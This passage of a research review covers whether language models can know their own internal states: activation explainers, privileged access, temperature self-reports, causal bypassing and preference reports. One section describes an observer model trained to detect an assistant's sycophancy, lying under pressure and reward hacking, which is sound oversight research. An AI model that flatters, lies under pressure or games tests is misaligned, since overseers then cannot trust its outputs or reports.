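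The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the one in the database. They also tested the explainers on two kinds of vector that were absent from training: whole activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. For these vectors, the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. All scores in the table are out of 100. Similarity is the average dot product between the explainer's activations and the target's, as a percentage.

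| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to target | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6 | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5 | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
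| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | – | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target's copy outperformed both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times the copy's size. The gap was modest on held-out features but large on full activations, where the trained Qwen scored less than half as high as the copy and lower than an untrained Llama.

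The scores on held-out features probably understate what the explainers learned, because the database's labels are unreliable. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They blamed the explainer outright for only about 27 of them and attributed about 43 others to poor labels. For instance, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The database labels it as technical terms related to computation, but the explainer correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

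The copy also needed much less data. Trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features and 89% on full activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46% of its own final scores, which were lower. On held-out features, that is roughly 54 points for the copy and 25 for Qwen. Looking up the most similar feature scored 58.5, but only with the entire training set. Li's prediction about labelled examples therefore held in this experiment, at least against a model as different as Qwen.

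### Patching activations and removing hints

The other two kinds of question are about the effects of an intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a computation to find out what it contributes. They run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", with a list of permitted answers in each prompt. Then they repeat the Paris run, but overwrite the activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those from the Rome run. If the answer changes from France to Italy, the activations at that location carried information about which country to name. The explainer receives the Paris text, the token, the layers and the copied vector, which is again inserted where a word would go. It has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what.

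For input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to which letter. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got the whole outcome right.

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
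| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

In all four comparisons, a copy of the target beat the other model. Training was essential. Untrained Qwen predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed its answer in roughly half.

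The widest gap, 25 points, is in the least mechanistic task, which asks whether a hint matters. This is a question about the policy, and Li, Guo and colleagues themselves compare the task to the work of Binder and colleagues. A copy of Qwen may succeed at it by simulating itself. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on their more varied questions.

Activation patching is mechanistic, because no ordinary run of a model reveals what happens when someone overwrites its activations. However, the explainers seem to have relied on the copied vector less than one would expect. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen without the vector, it still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes correctly, compared with 64.0% with it. For Llama the figure fell from 48.6% to 45.2%. Without the vector, the explainer had no direct information about what the researchers had copied in, but it still beat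 the other model, which had the vector. Much of its skill must come from the text, the position and the layers, and perhaps from working out what the target would answer if nobody intervened. Belinda Li warns of shortcuts like this in her post. A model can learn to say that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of" without examining itself, because this is obvious from the text.

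### Selfhood or shared representation

The feature results raise doubt about whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture as the target and very similar training, described the target's features just as well as a copy of the target did. If Llama-3-8B counts as M2, then M1 did not beat M2, and the result fails Li's test for privileged access. The replication with Gemma-2-9B raises more doubt, because a copy of the target scored 43.5 on held-out features while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the higher score to abilities that instruction tuning adds, which outweighed a slightly worse match between that model's activations and the target's.

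An explainer's performance depended largely on how similar its activations were to the target's. The two versions of Llama-3.1-70B in the table show this most clearly. They are the same model, but for one version the researchers first trained the projection to bring the target's vectors close to the 70B model's own, which raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen's projection started from random values, so Qwen might have done better with the same training.

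Explainers also made little use of information about which layer a vector came from. When Li, Guo and colleagues deleted the layer number from the question or replaced it with a wrong one, about three-quarters of the words in the descriptions stayed the same. If the explainer relied on a model of its own layers, its descriptions should have changed more. The result fits better with the idea that the explainer interprets the vector using a representation it shares with the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates explainer and target further by using a single Qwen3-4B model to describe activations from several other models. Each new model requires only a new adapter.

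Song and colleagues raised the same objection to self-prediction. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge the role of similarity, concluding that a target's features are "best explained by itself and its variants", but they still call the advantage privileged access. The name hardly matters to a developer, who always has a copy of the target, and the copy learns from fewer labels. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually start explainers from a copy of the target because this tends to work better.

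The feature experiment also tests only one of Li's two reasons. Every explainer receives the same vector, so all have equal access to the target, and the copy's lead has to come from shared representation. In ordinary use, a model answering questions about its own features would have to find the relevant activity in its current computation, without a researcher extracting it and putting it in the prompt.

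Another limitation is that the target stays frozen while the researchers train the explainer, so the trained explainer has different weights from the model it describes. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense, but argue that explaining existing models is more useful. The later experiments by Guo and colleagues did test a trained model's explanations against its own current behaviour, but only for questions about behaviour. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) caution more generally that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task and reveal nothing about a general capacity.

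### An observer that receives no vector

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) removes the researcher's help. It adds a new role, the observer, alongside the user and assistant in a conversation with Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations from the conversation so far. It is mainly trained to predict facts about what the assistant will do and to infer from a reply what hidden instruction the assistant was following, such as to speak like a pirate. Meanwhile, additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

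The researchers then tested the observer on problems that were not in its training data, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (cheating to pass a test). They measured the AUROC, the probability that the observer scores a random case of the behaviour higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

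This comparison comes closer to testing access, since nobody gives the observer an activation. But the gap may exaggerate the benefit of shared weights. A more capable outside model that only read the transcripts, with no training on Qwen's behaviour, scored 0.828. The two trained outsiders did much worse, which suggests that they had weaknesses besides a lack of access. The comparison also lacks a close relative of Qwen3.6-27B, the kind of observer that matched the target in the feature experiment. Although the observer can use the assistant's activations, it answers questions about what the assistant did or would do, so its success doesn't show that it could name the features responsible.

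The model did better when it described the assistant in the third person, which is odd for a theory of self-knowledge. After the same training, the assistant averaged 0.877 when asked about itself in the first person.

### Whether a description goes beyond the input

An explainer may also produce correct descriptions without learning anything about the target's computation. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and a researcher passes the resulting activations to an explainer and asks which currency the country uses. If the explainer answers "dollar", it may have decoded that from the activations, or it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training.

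*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two existing methods on questions like the one about currency, using the same model as target and explainer. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the explainer without training it first, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the explainer. The baseline had the original text and the question but no activations from the target. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIT and the baseline each averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, higher than either method. In a further test, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most question types.

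These results show that the benchmark doesn't require the target's activations, but they don't quite show that the correct answers were independent of the target's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out in a footnote that when the explainer is a copy of the target, it can compute the same activations from the text. A fair test therefore needs a target that has information its explainer lacks.

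Millicent Li and colleagues built a test called PersonaQA. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The explainer, LIT, never saw the biographies, and the prompt that produced the activations did not contain the answers. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names, such as when a person had a name typical of their home country. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT got no more than 8% right on any attribute. With wholly invented attributes, it got none right.

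They then reversed the setup: the explainer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful explainer should never have given the invented answers, but LIT gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these could be lucky guesses, but the higher scores are hard to explain that way. The explainer apparently attributed its own knowledge to the target.

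Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reply to this criticism. They trained explainers on about a million varied examples, including questions about hidden instructions and predictions of the text before or after the passage that produced an activation. The explainers learned only from the original models' activations. The researchers then tested them on copies of those models fine-tuned on biographies from their own version of PersonaQA, which had shuffled attributes. For the open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% without explainer training to about 14% with it. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. Another test used 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The explainer found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

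So activations can give an explainer information that is in neither the input nor its own training, but the explainer recovers it unreliably. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that their explainers often guess wrong and give an answer even when their confidence is low. Some of these errors may occur because the target models' activations did not encode the facts robustly. The targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

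The criticism applies to some of Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments more than others. When explaining a full activation, an explainer could get part of its score by recovering the words of the text that produced it. A dictionary feature doesn't come from any particular text, so the explainer has no input to reconstruct. In the patching experiment, the scores without the copied vector serve as the equivalent of Millicent Li's baseline, and they were nearly as high as the scores with it.

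Unsupported descriptions remain a problem even with better training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied a method that trains one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. As training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the target model's behaviour, but they also included more details that the context did not support. Chen reduced this increase, without making the descriptions less useful, by training on the whole range of activations that would fit a description.

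## The view that a true report also needs the right cause

A model that describes itself will sometimes be right by luck, as will an explainer that adds details the evidence doesn't support. Many researchers therefore count a correct self-description as self-knowledge only if it came about in the right way, but they disagree about what that way is. The most permissive requirement is that the state a model describes must help cause the description. A stricter requirement is that the model must have a more reliable way of learning the fact than an outsider who does the same amount of computation or less. The strictest is that the report must come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state and does not merely vary with it.

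### A causal link from state to report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the permissive requirement. Under their definition, which they call lightweight, a model introspects when it correctly describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the description. The definition does not require the connection to be direct or the model to know its state better than anyone else could.

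Comșa and Shanahan reject one example and accept another. In the first, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Some of its other claims could correspond to something real. For instance, it said it had chosen to rhyme in couplets, and the rhyme in the opening lines did influence the lines that followed. However, they think it far more likely that the model was imitating human accounts of writing in its training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) qualifies this kind of explanation. Training data can fully account for the form of a sentence while some internal state still helps produce it. A sentence that comes entirely from training data can also happen to be true, so imitation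 is a reason to withhold belief in a report but doesn't prove it false.

The accepted example concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The program divides each token's score z by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The user or developer chooses the setting, and the model cannot look it up. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding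 across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

Here the temperature clearly helps cause the report. It affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its report. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that the model's judgments were not always accurate. They wanted to clarify a concept and left it to others to measure how often such reports are right.

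The definition doesn't specify which causal processes count, and *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* points out that it is easy to invent processes that shouldn't. Suppose a developer reads a model's activations, finds signs of uncertainty and types "you are uncertain" into the prompt. If the model repeats this, its report is accurate and its internal state caused it, but the developer, rather than the model, observed that state.

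### The dispute over sampling temperature

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and two colleagues object to the temperature example by comparing it to a fever. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly. Their state caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, but anyone else in the room could have learned about the fever the same way. Likewise, anyone can read a model's sentence about elephants and guess the model's sampling temperature. If that is all the model does, a developer could get the same information from an external evaluator.

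They propose that a system introspects when it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could by any method that takes no more computation. The process need not be perfectly reliable. The comparison is based on the amount of computation, so slower hardware alone doesn't put the outsider at a disadvantage.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reaches the same conclusion about the temperature example with a different test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for introspective awareness. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to say so fails this criterion. Third, the state's influence on the report must be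 internal, meaning that it must not pass through text the model has already produced. Fourth, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, Lindsey's term for what this account calls a second-order representation. The temperature report fails the third criterion, as does a model's report that it has been jailbroken if the model realised this only by reading its own strange replies.

Lindsey finds the definition by Song, Lederman and colleagues more compelling than the lightweight one, but internality differs from having an advantage over outsiders. A model might use its activations to report that it is processing something about France, without consulting any of its output. If the prompt is about Paris, an outsider could say the same from reading the prompt.

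Song, Lederman and colleagues also tested whether the temperature reports are accurate. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the original Gemini models were no longer available. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each combination three times. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always called its temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one. Three of the four also answered "high" more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

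A second experiment kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Models reflected on a sentence they had just written, judged one of their own sentences in a fresh conversation, and judged another model's sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models were no better at judging themselves than at judging other models.

These results count against the example more than the definition. A model that guesses at chance doesn't meet the accuracy condition, so the lightweight definition excludes it too. The definitions differ only on a model that correctly infers its temperature from its own text, and neither experiment produced one. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about because it takes effect after the last layer, so the activations can't reflect it until the sampled tokens come back as input. At that point, the model could still have an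 advantage over an outsider. It has just computed the probability of each token, so it might detect that the program keeps picking tokens to which it had assigned low probability. An outsider would have to run the model to discover this. The tested models showed no sign of using this information.

Defining introspection by comparison with outsiders has the awkward consequence that a model can stop introspecting although nothing inside it has changed. Suppose a model reliably reports which concept is active in it, and the only alternative is an analysis of its activations that takes a lot of computation. If researchers then invent a probe that does the job better with little computation, the model no longer introspects. That may be acceptable to a developer, who wants to know whether asking the model is worthwhile. Song, Lederman and colleagues say they want to capture what matters in practice,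 and concede that their definition won't match every intuition about extreme cases.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying that the outsider sees only the model's input and output text. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if this outsider cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. The researchers used this standard to test an earlier report that models can control their activations. They told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. Unknown to the model, the score came from a probe on its activations that measured, for example, positive sentiment. Since the text stayed the same, the model could not raise its score by writing something more cheerful. Across four open models and three datasets, control was small and inconsistent. In one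 sentiment test, the probe's output rose over the turns even when the score was random or rewarded negative sentiment. The experiment tested control, so it doesn't show that models cannot report such states. But it suggests the models in the earlier study may have succeeded by using what was visible in the text.

### When a state represents another state

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but deny that privileged access is enough. They first point out that every computation in a language model works on the model's activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it reads information from its own activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on how it represents sentiment. So a correct answer that depends on activations doesn't by itself show that the model has done anything beyond its ordinary processing.

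Their second argument imagines a simple rule for detecting tampering. Suppose that when researchers alter a model's activations, the norm of the activation vector h (its length, written ‖h‖) tends to increase. A model could contain a mechanism equivalent to

if ‖h‖ > c, output "my activations were altered",

where c is some threshold. The resulting reports could be highly reliable. The altered state would cause them, and the cause would be internal. An outsider who saw only the prompt could not do as well. However, the mechanism responds to a large number and does not monitor the state as such. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Following the philosopher William Ramsey, they argue that calling the strip a representation of temperature explains nothing further unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

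They explain what would be missing by comparison with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by adding two numbers. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as the type of each one, and act on that description. Transformers always use their hidden states as an ordinary program uses its values. To meet the strict requirement, they must also represent those states, as a reflective program does with its values.

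It is hard to tell from outside what a state represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a state that is equally active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. The state might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States, and its activity alone doesn't settle which. The paper argues that a self-report is evidence about a state only if it is about that state, because a causal connection alone doesn't give the report anything to be right or wrong about.

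Lindsey tries to avoid the problem through the choice of question. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" merely because of that tendency. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought is more informative, because the stimulus doesn't directly favour the word "yes", so something in the model must first register that the thought is unusual. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence, and the threshold rule shows why, since it would also produce a "yes" without any representation of a thought.

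Singh and colleagues offer no direct test either, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Their experiments, on whether models can tell altered activations from strange prompts, test a weaker condition. They do suggest what better evidence would look like. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and later computation should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from its usual cue by testing cases with a high norm but no tampering, and cases where tampering leaves the norm unchanged. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes some way toward this by intervening on the internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where it locates it.

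This dispute is partly about which human ability a model is supposed to share. Singh and colleagues distinguish three philosophical accounts of self-knowledge. On the inner-sense account, which David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, a mind scans its own states somewhat as perception scans the world. On Peter Carruthers's inferential account, people work out their own states by the same reasoning they apply to others. On Alex Byrne's transparency account, someone answers "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. The strict requirement fits the inner-sense account and related accounts that replace the scan with higher-order beliefs. Singh and colleagues say that their criticism targets these views and that the inferential account is easier to satisfy.

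Comșa and Shanahan take no position on how people introspect, but their definition follows accounts on which people apply their theory of other minds to themselves. On these accounts, a model that reads its own sentence and draws a conclusion does much the same thing as a person explaining their own recent behaviour. Self-simulation, which may explain Binder and colleagues' results, looks more like Byrne's procedure, since the model finds out what it would answer by working out an answer. Singh and colleagues grant that self-simulation involves privileged access but say it requires nothing second-order.

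### Causal bypassing

Even the causal requirement is hard to test. The obvious method is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes to match. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may affect the report by a path that doesn't go through the state. In a grounded report, the causal order is

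intervention → state → report.

In what they call causal bypassing, the intervention changes the state and separately changes the report. The report is accurate either way.

For example, researchers may fine-tune a model to take more risks and find that it now describes itself as risk-seeking. The training could have created a preference for risk and also stored the sentence "I am risk-seeking" as a fact. In that case, the model would still report the preference even if it disappeared. A hint in a prompt can likewise influence a model's answer and separately lead the model to mention the hint. Similarly, a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow* may correctly guess that they are relying on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They may not have noticed themselves doing it.

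The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot store a fact about what a model will be like in every possible context. A report that depends on the model's current state could, in principle, remain accurate where stored facts are missing or out of date. In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman defines introspection as requiring the model to form its self-description on the spot rather than recall a stored one. To make recall less likely to succeed, Ackerman uses games in which the model can either answer a question, and gain or lose a point, or pass by outputting an arbitrary token. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Stored information could still explain success in one such game, but this becomes less plausible as the variety of games increases.

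Morris and Plunkett originally thought Lindsey's concept-injection experiment was one convincing exception to their worry. In it, models sometimes correctly reported that researchers had added a concept to their activations. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with tampering, so it seemed unlikely to cause a report of tampering directly. A commenter on their post disagreed, because an injected concept might incline a model to say "yes" so that it can then talk about the concept. Similarly, a playwright who has bet that they can work "aardvark" naturally into a scene about brain stimulation might have the patient say "yes" when the surgeon asks if they feel anything, so that the patient can then describe an aardvark. Lindsey then ran a version in which the model was to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so it could bring up the injected concept just as easily after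 saying "no". The results were similar. The commenter considered this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, but still wanted more experiments.

### Preferences that a model learns from choices

Plunkett had already worked on an experiment in which bypassing is a live possibility. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random importance for each attribute between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option o with the higher value of

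ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where ωᵢ is the importance of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's normalised score on it. (The paper calls these importances attribute weights, but they are not the model's parameters.) The models saw 50 choices for each character and never saw the importances themselves.

The researchers then had the models choose between new pairs of options and used logistic regression to estimate how much weight their choices gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating the choice. The models therefore could not infer their preferences from their own answers. They could not rely on common sense either, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The table shows the correlations.

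| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Importances implied by choices, against the intended ones | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports of the original models, against the fine-tuned models' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports of the fine-tuned models, against their own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on preferences that nobody had trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
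| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights their choices imply is about 0.80. The improvement on untrained preferences suggests that training on reports taught the models something general. But this improvement is weaker evidence of self-observation than the result on random preferences, because the models' original preferences presumably follow common sense. A model could describe them by applying a theory of what people like, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did.

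Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models introspect. The models may have come to describe Macbeth's preferences accurately as a side effect of learning to choose as he would. Their reports would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes their choices, and no further comparison of choices with reports could rule this out.

### Two checkpoints that choose well and report differently

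Atkinson and colleagues addressed this question by looking inside open models from the Qwen3 family. They repeated the experiment, training rank-8 adapters on the same kind of choices and never on reports. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the intended preferences, p, and the preferences implied by a model's choices, p̂. They measured report accuracy, which they call faithfulness, as the correlation between p̂ and the preferences the model reports, p̃.

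Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Before training, all but the smallest reported their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After the models learned arbitrary preferences, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report accurately again. The 4-billion and 8-billion models ended with negative report accuracy, meaning they tended to describe the opposite of the preferences they acted on. The researchers could not fully explain this.

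They then tuned the training of the largest model and compared two checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The model learned to act on the preferences before it could report them accurately. At step 1,000, its decision performance was 0.82, but its report accuracy was about 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and report accuracy to 0.83.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers and observed when the choices and reports stopped matching the intended preferences. In the later checkpoint, removal took effect five to six layers earlier than in the first. The researchers suspect that the network already has machinery for putting such information into words, and that this machinery can use the preferences only if they are available at an early enough layer. This fits the architecture, since each layer can draw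 only on the layers below it.

A further experiment tested the idea by restricting where a model could store what it learned. Qwen3-14B never learned to report accurately when training could change all 40 of its layers. Its reports were markedly more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. The smaller number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this, because training only later layers didn't help. Report accuracy was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen.

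All these reports came without written reasoning. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This may be because written words re-enter the network at the first layer, so writing could carry information from late layers back to where the reporting machinery can use it. The result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

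The delay may be specific to Qwen. In Gemma-4 models, report accuracy either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Only the 31-billion-parameter version reported accurately. The accurate adapter that the researchers examined again relied on earlier layers.

### Shared machinery for choosing and reporting

If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce the choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on small adapters that each learned the preferences of one new character. For each character, they trained two adapters on identical data, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on the late one. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but report accuracy was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one.

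They measured what each part of an adapter contributes with attribution patching. This involves turning the adapter up from zero to full strength in steps and estimating how much each of its outputs contributes to the resulting change in the model's predictions. Doing this for choices gives a long list of scores, a, and doing it for reports gives another, b. The attribution similarity of the two tasks is the cosine

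a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The contribution to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contribution to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The difference in similarity was still 0.21 in a sample of ten pairs that the researchers had not selected for accuracy or performance.

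Attribution scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top k, and tested what remained on the other task. The measure was the share of the adapter's effect that survived,

1 − KL(full ‖ top k) / KL(full ‖ none),

where KL is the divergence between the next-token predictions of two versions of the model. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover a given share. The parts that mattered for choosing were therefore much more useful for reporting in the accurate models, and the reverse was also true.

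This is good evidence that accurate reporters store the preferences where both tasks can use them. It counts against the simplest version of causal bypassing, in which training creates a preference in one place and a description of it in another. However, a shared source does not show that the decision process causes the report. The model may report its preferences by retrieving them, without running anything like the process it uses to choose.

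The results also don't meet the stricter requirements. The researchers inferred the preferences from 16 choices per character, each a single token, whereas each reported preference was the average of 24 longer answers. An outsider would therefore need less computation to learn the preferences by sampling choices than by asking the model. Nothing in the experiment shows that the model represents the preferences as its own states, or as states at all.

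Every accurate adapter in this comparison used the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one used the early checkpoint, so some other change between the two checkpoints might explain the difference in similarity. A test within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. Across its 100 characters, attribution similarity correlated with report accuracy at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. Atkinson and colleagues call this correlation a sign of life.

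They also stress that the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap. High similarity is stronger evidence than low similarity, since few inaccurate reporters scored high but many accurate ones scored low. The accurate models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", which produce accurate reports through a process unconnected to how they choose.

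The preferences in these experiments are facts about behaviour, so anyone who can sample the model's choices can check its reports without looking inside it. But both checkpoints chose well and gave definite numbers when asked for their preferences. If the behaviour were too rare or too resource-intensive to observe, an investigator couldn't tell from their answers alone which one to believe, and would need evidence about the mechanism even though the question is about the policy. However, Atkinson and colleagues needed preferences they could check to learn which internal pattern goes with accurate reports. They don't know whether the same pattern would identify accurate reports about anything more complicated than five numbers.

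## When behaviour leaves a question about oneself unanswered

Sampling a model's outputs cannot answer some questions about the model, because the answers can differ between two models that behave identically on every possible input.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations can settle its value. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a very general definition. An investigator starts with a set of candidates, meaning everything that might be the case. A quantity is identifiable if all the candidates that would produce the same observations agree on its value. For a language model with a known architecture, the candidates are the possible settings of the weights, θ, and the most that anyone could observe from outside is the complete policy, π. Let g(θ) be any property of the weights or of the computation they carry out. The policy settles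 g only if

g(θ) = g(θ′) whenever θ and θ′ give the same policy.

If two settings give the same policy but different values of g, someone who knew the probability of every token after every possible text still couldn't tell which value was right. Basse and Bojinov also allow for quantities that some observations determine and others don't, so g may be knowable for one policy and not for another.

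### A network with two weights

A very small network shows how this works. It has one input, x, one hidden unit and one output:

y = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

The table compares two settings of its weights, (w₁, w₂).

| Property | (2, 3) | (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for positive x | 6x | 6x |
| Output for negative x | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the weights | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden activation at x = 1 | 2 | 6 |
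| Output at x = 1 with the hidden activation clamped to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1 with the hidden activation halved | 3 | 3 |

An observer who knows the formula can find the product of the weights by trying x = 1, which gives 6. The observer can also tell that both weights are positive, because a negative w₁ would give non-zero outputs only for negative x, and a negative w₂ would make the non-zero outputs negative. But the observer can't determine the individual weights from the outputs, because the weights (2c, 3/c) compute the same function for any positive c.

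The hidden activation depends on that division, and so does the effect of clamping the activation (fixing it at a chosen value whatever the input). However, some questions about the network's internals can be answered from its behaviour. The hidden unit is active at x = 1 under both settings, and halving its activation halves the output in both. One therefore has to apply the criterion to each question separately.

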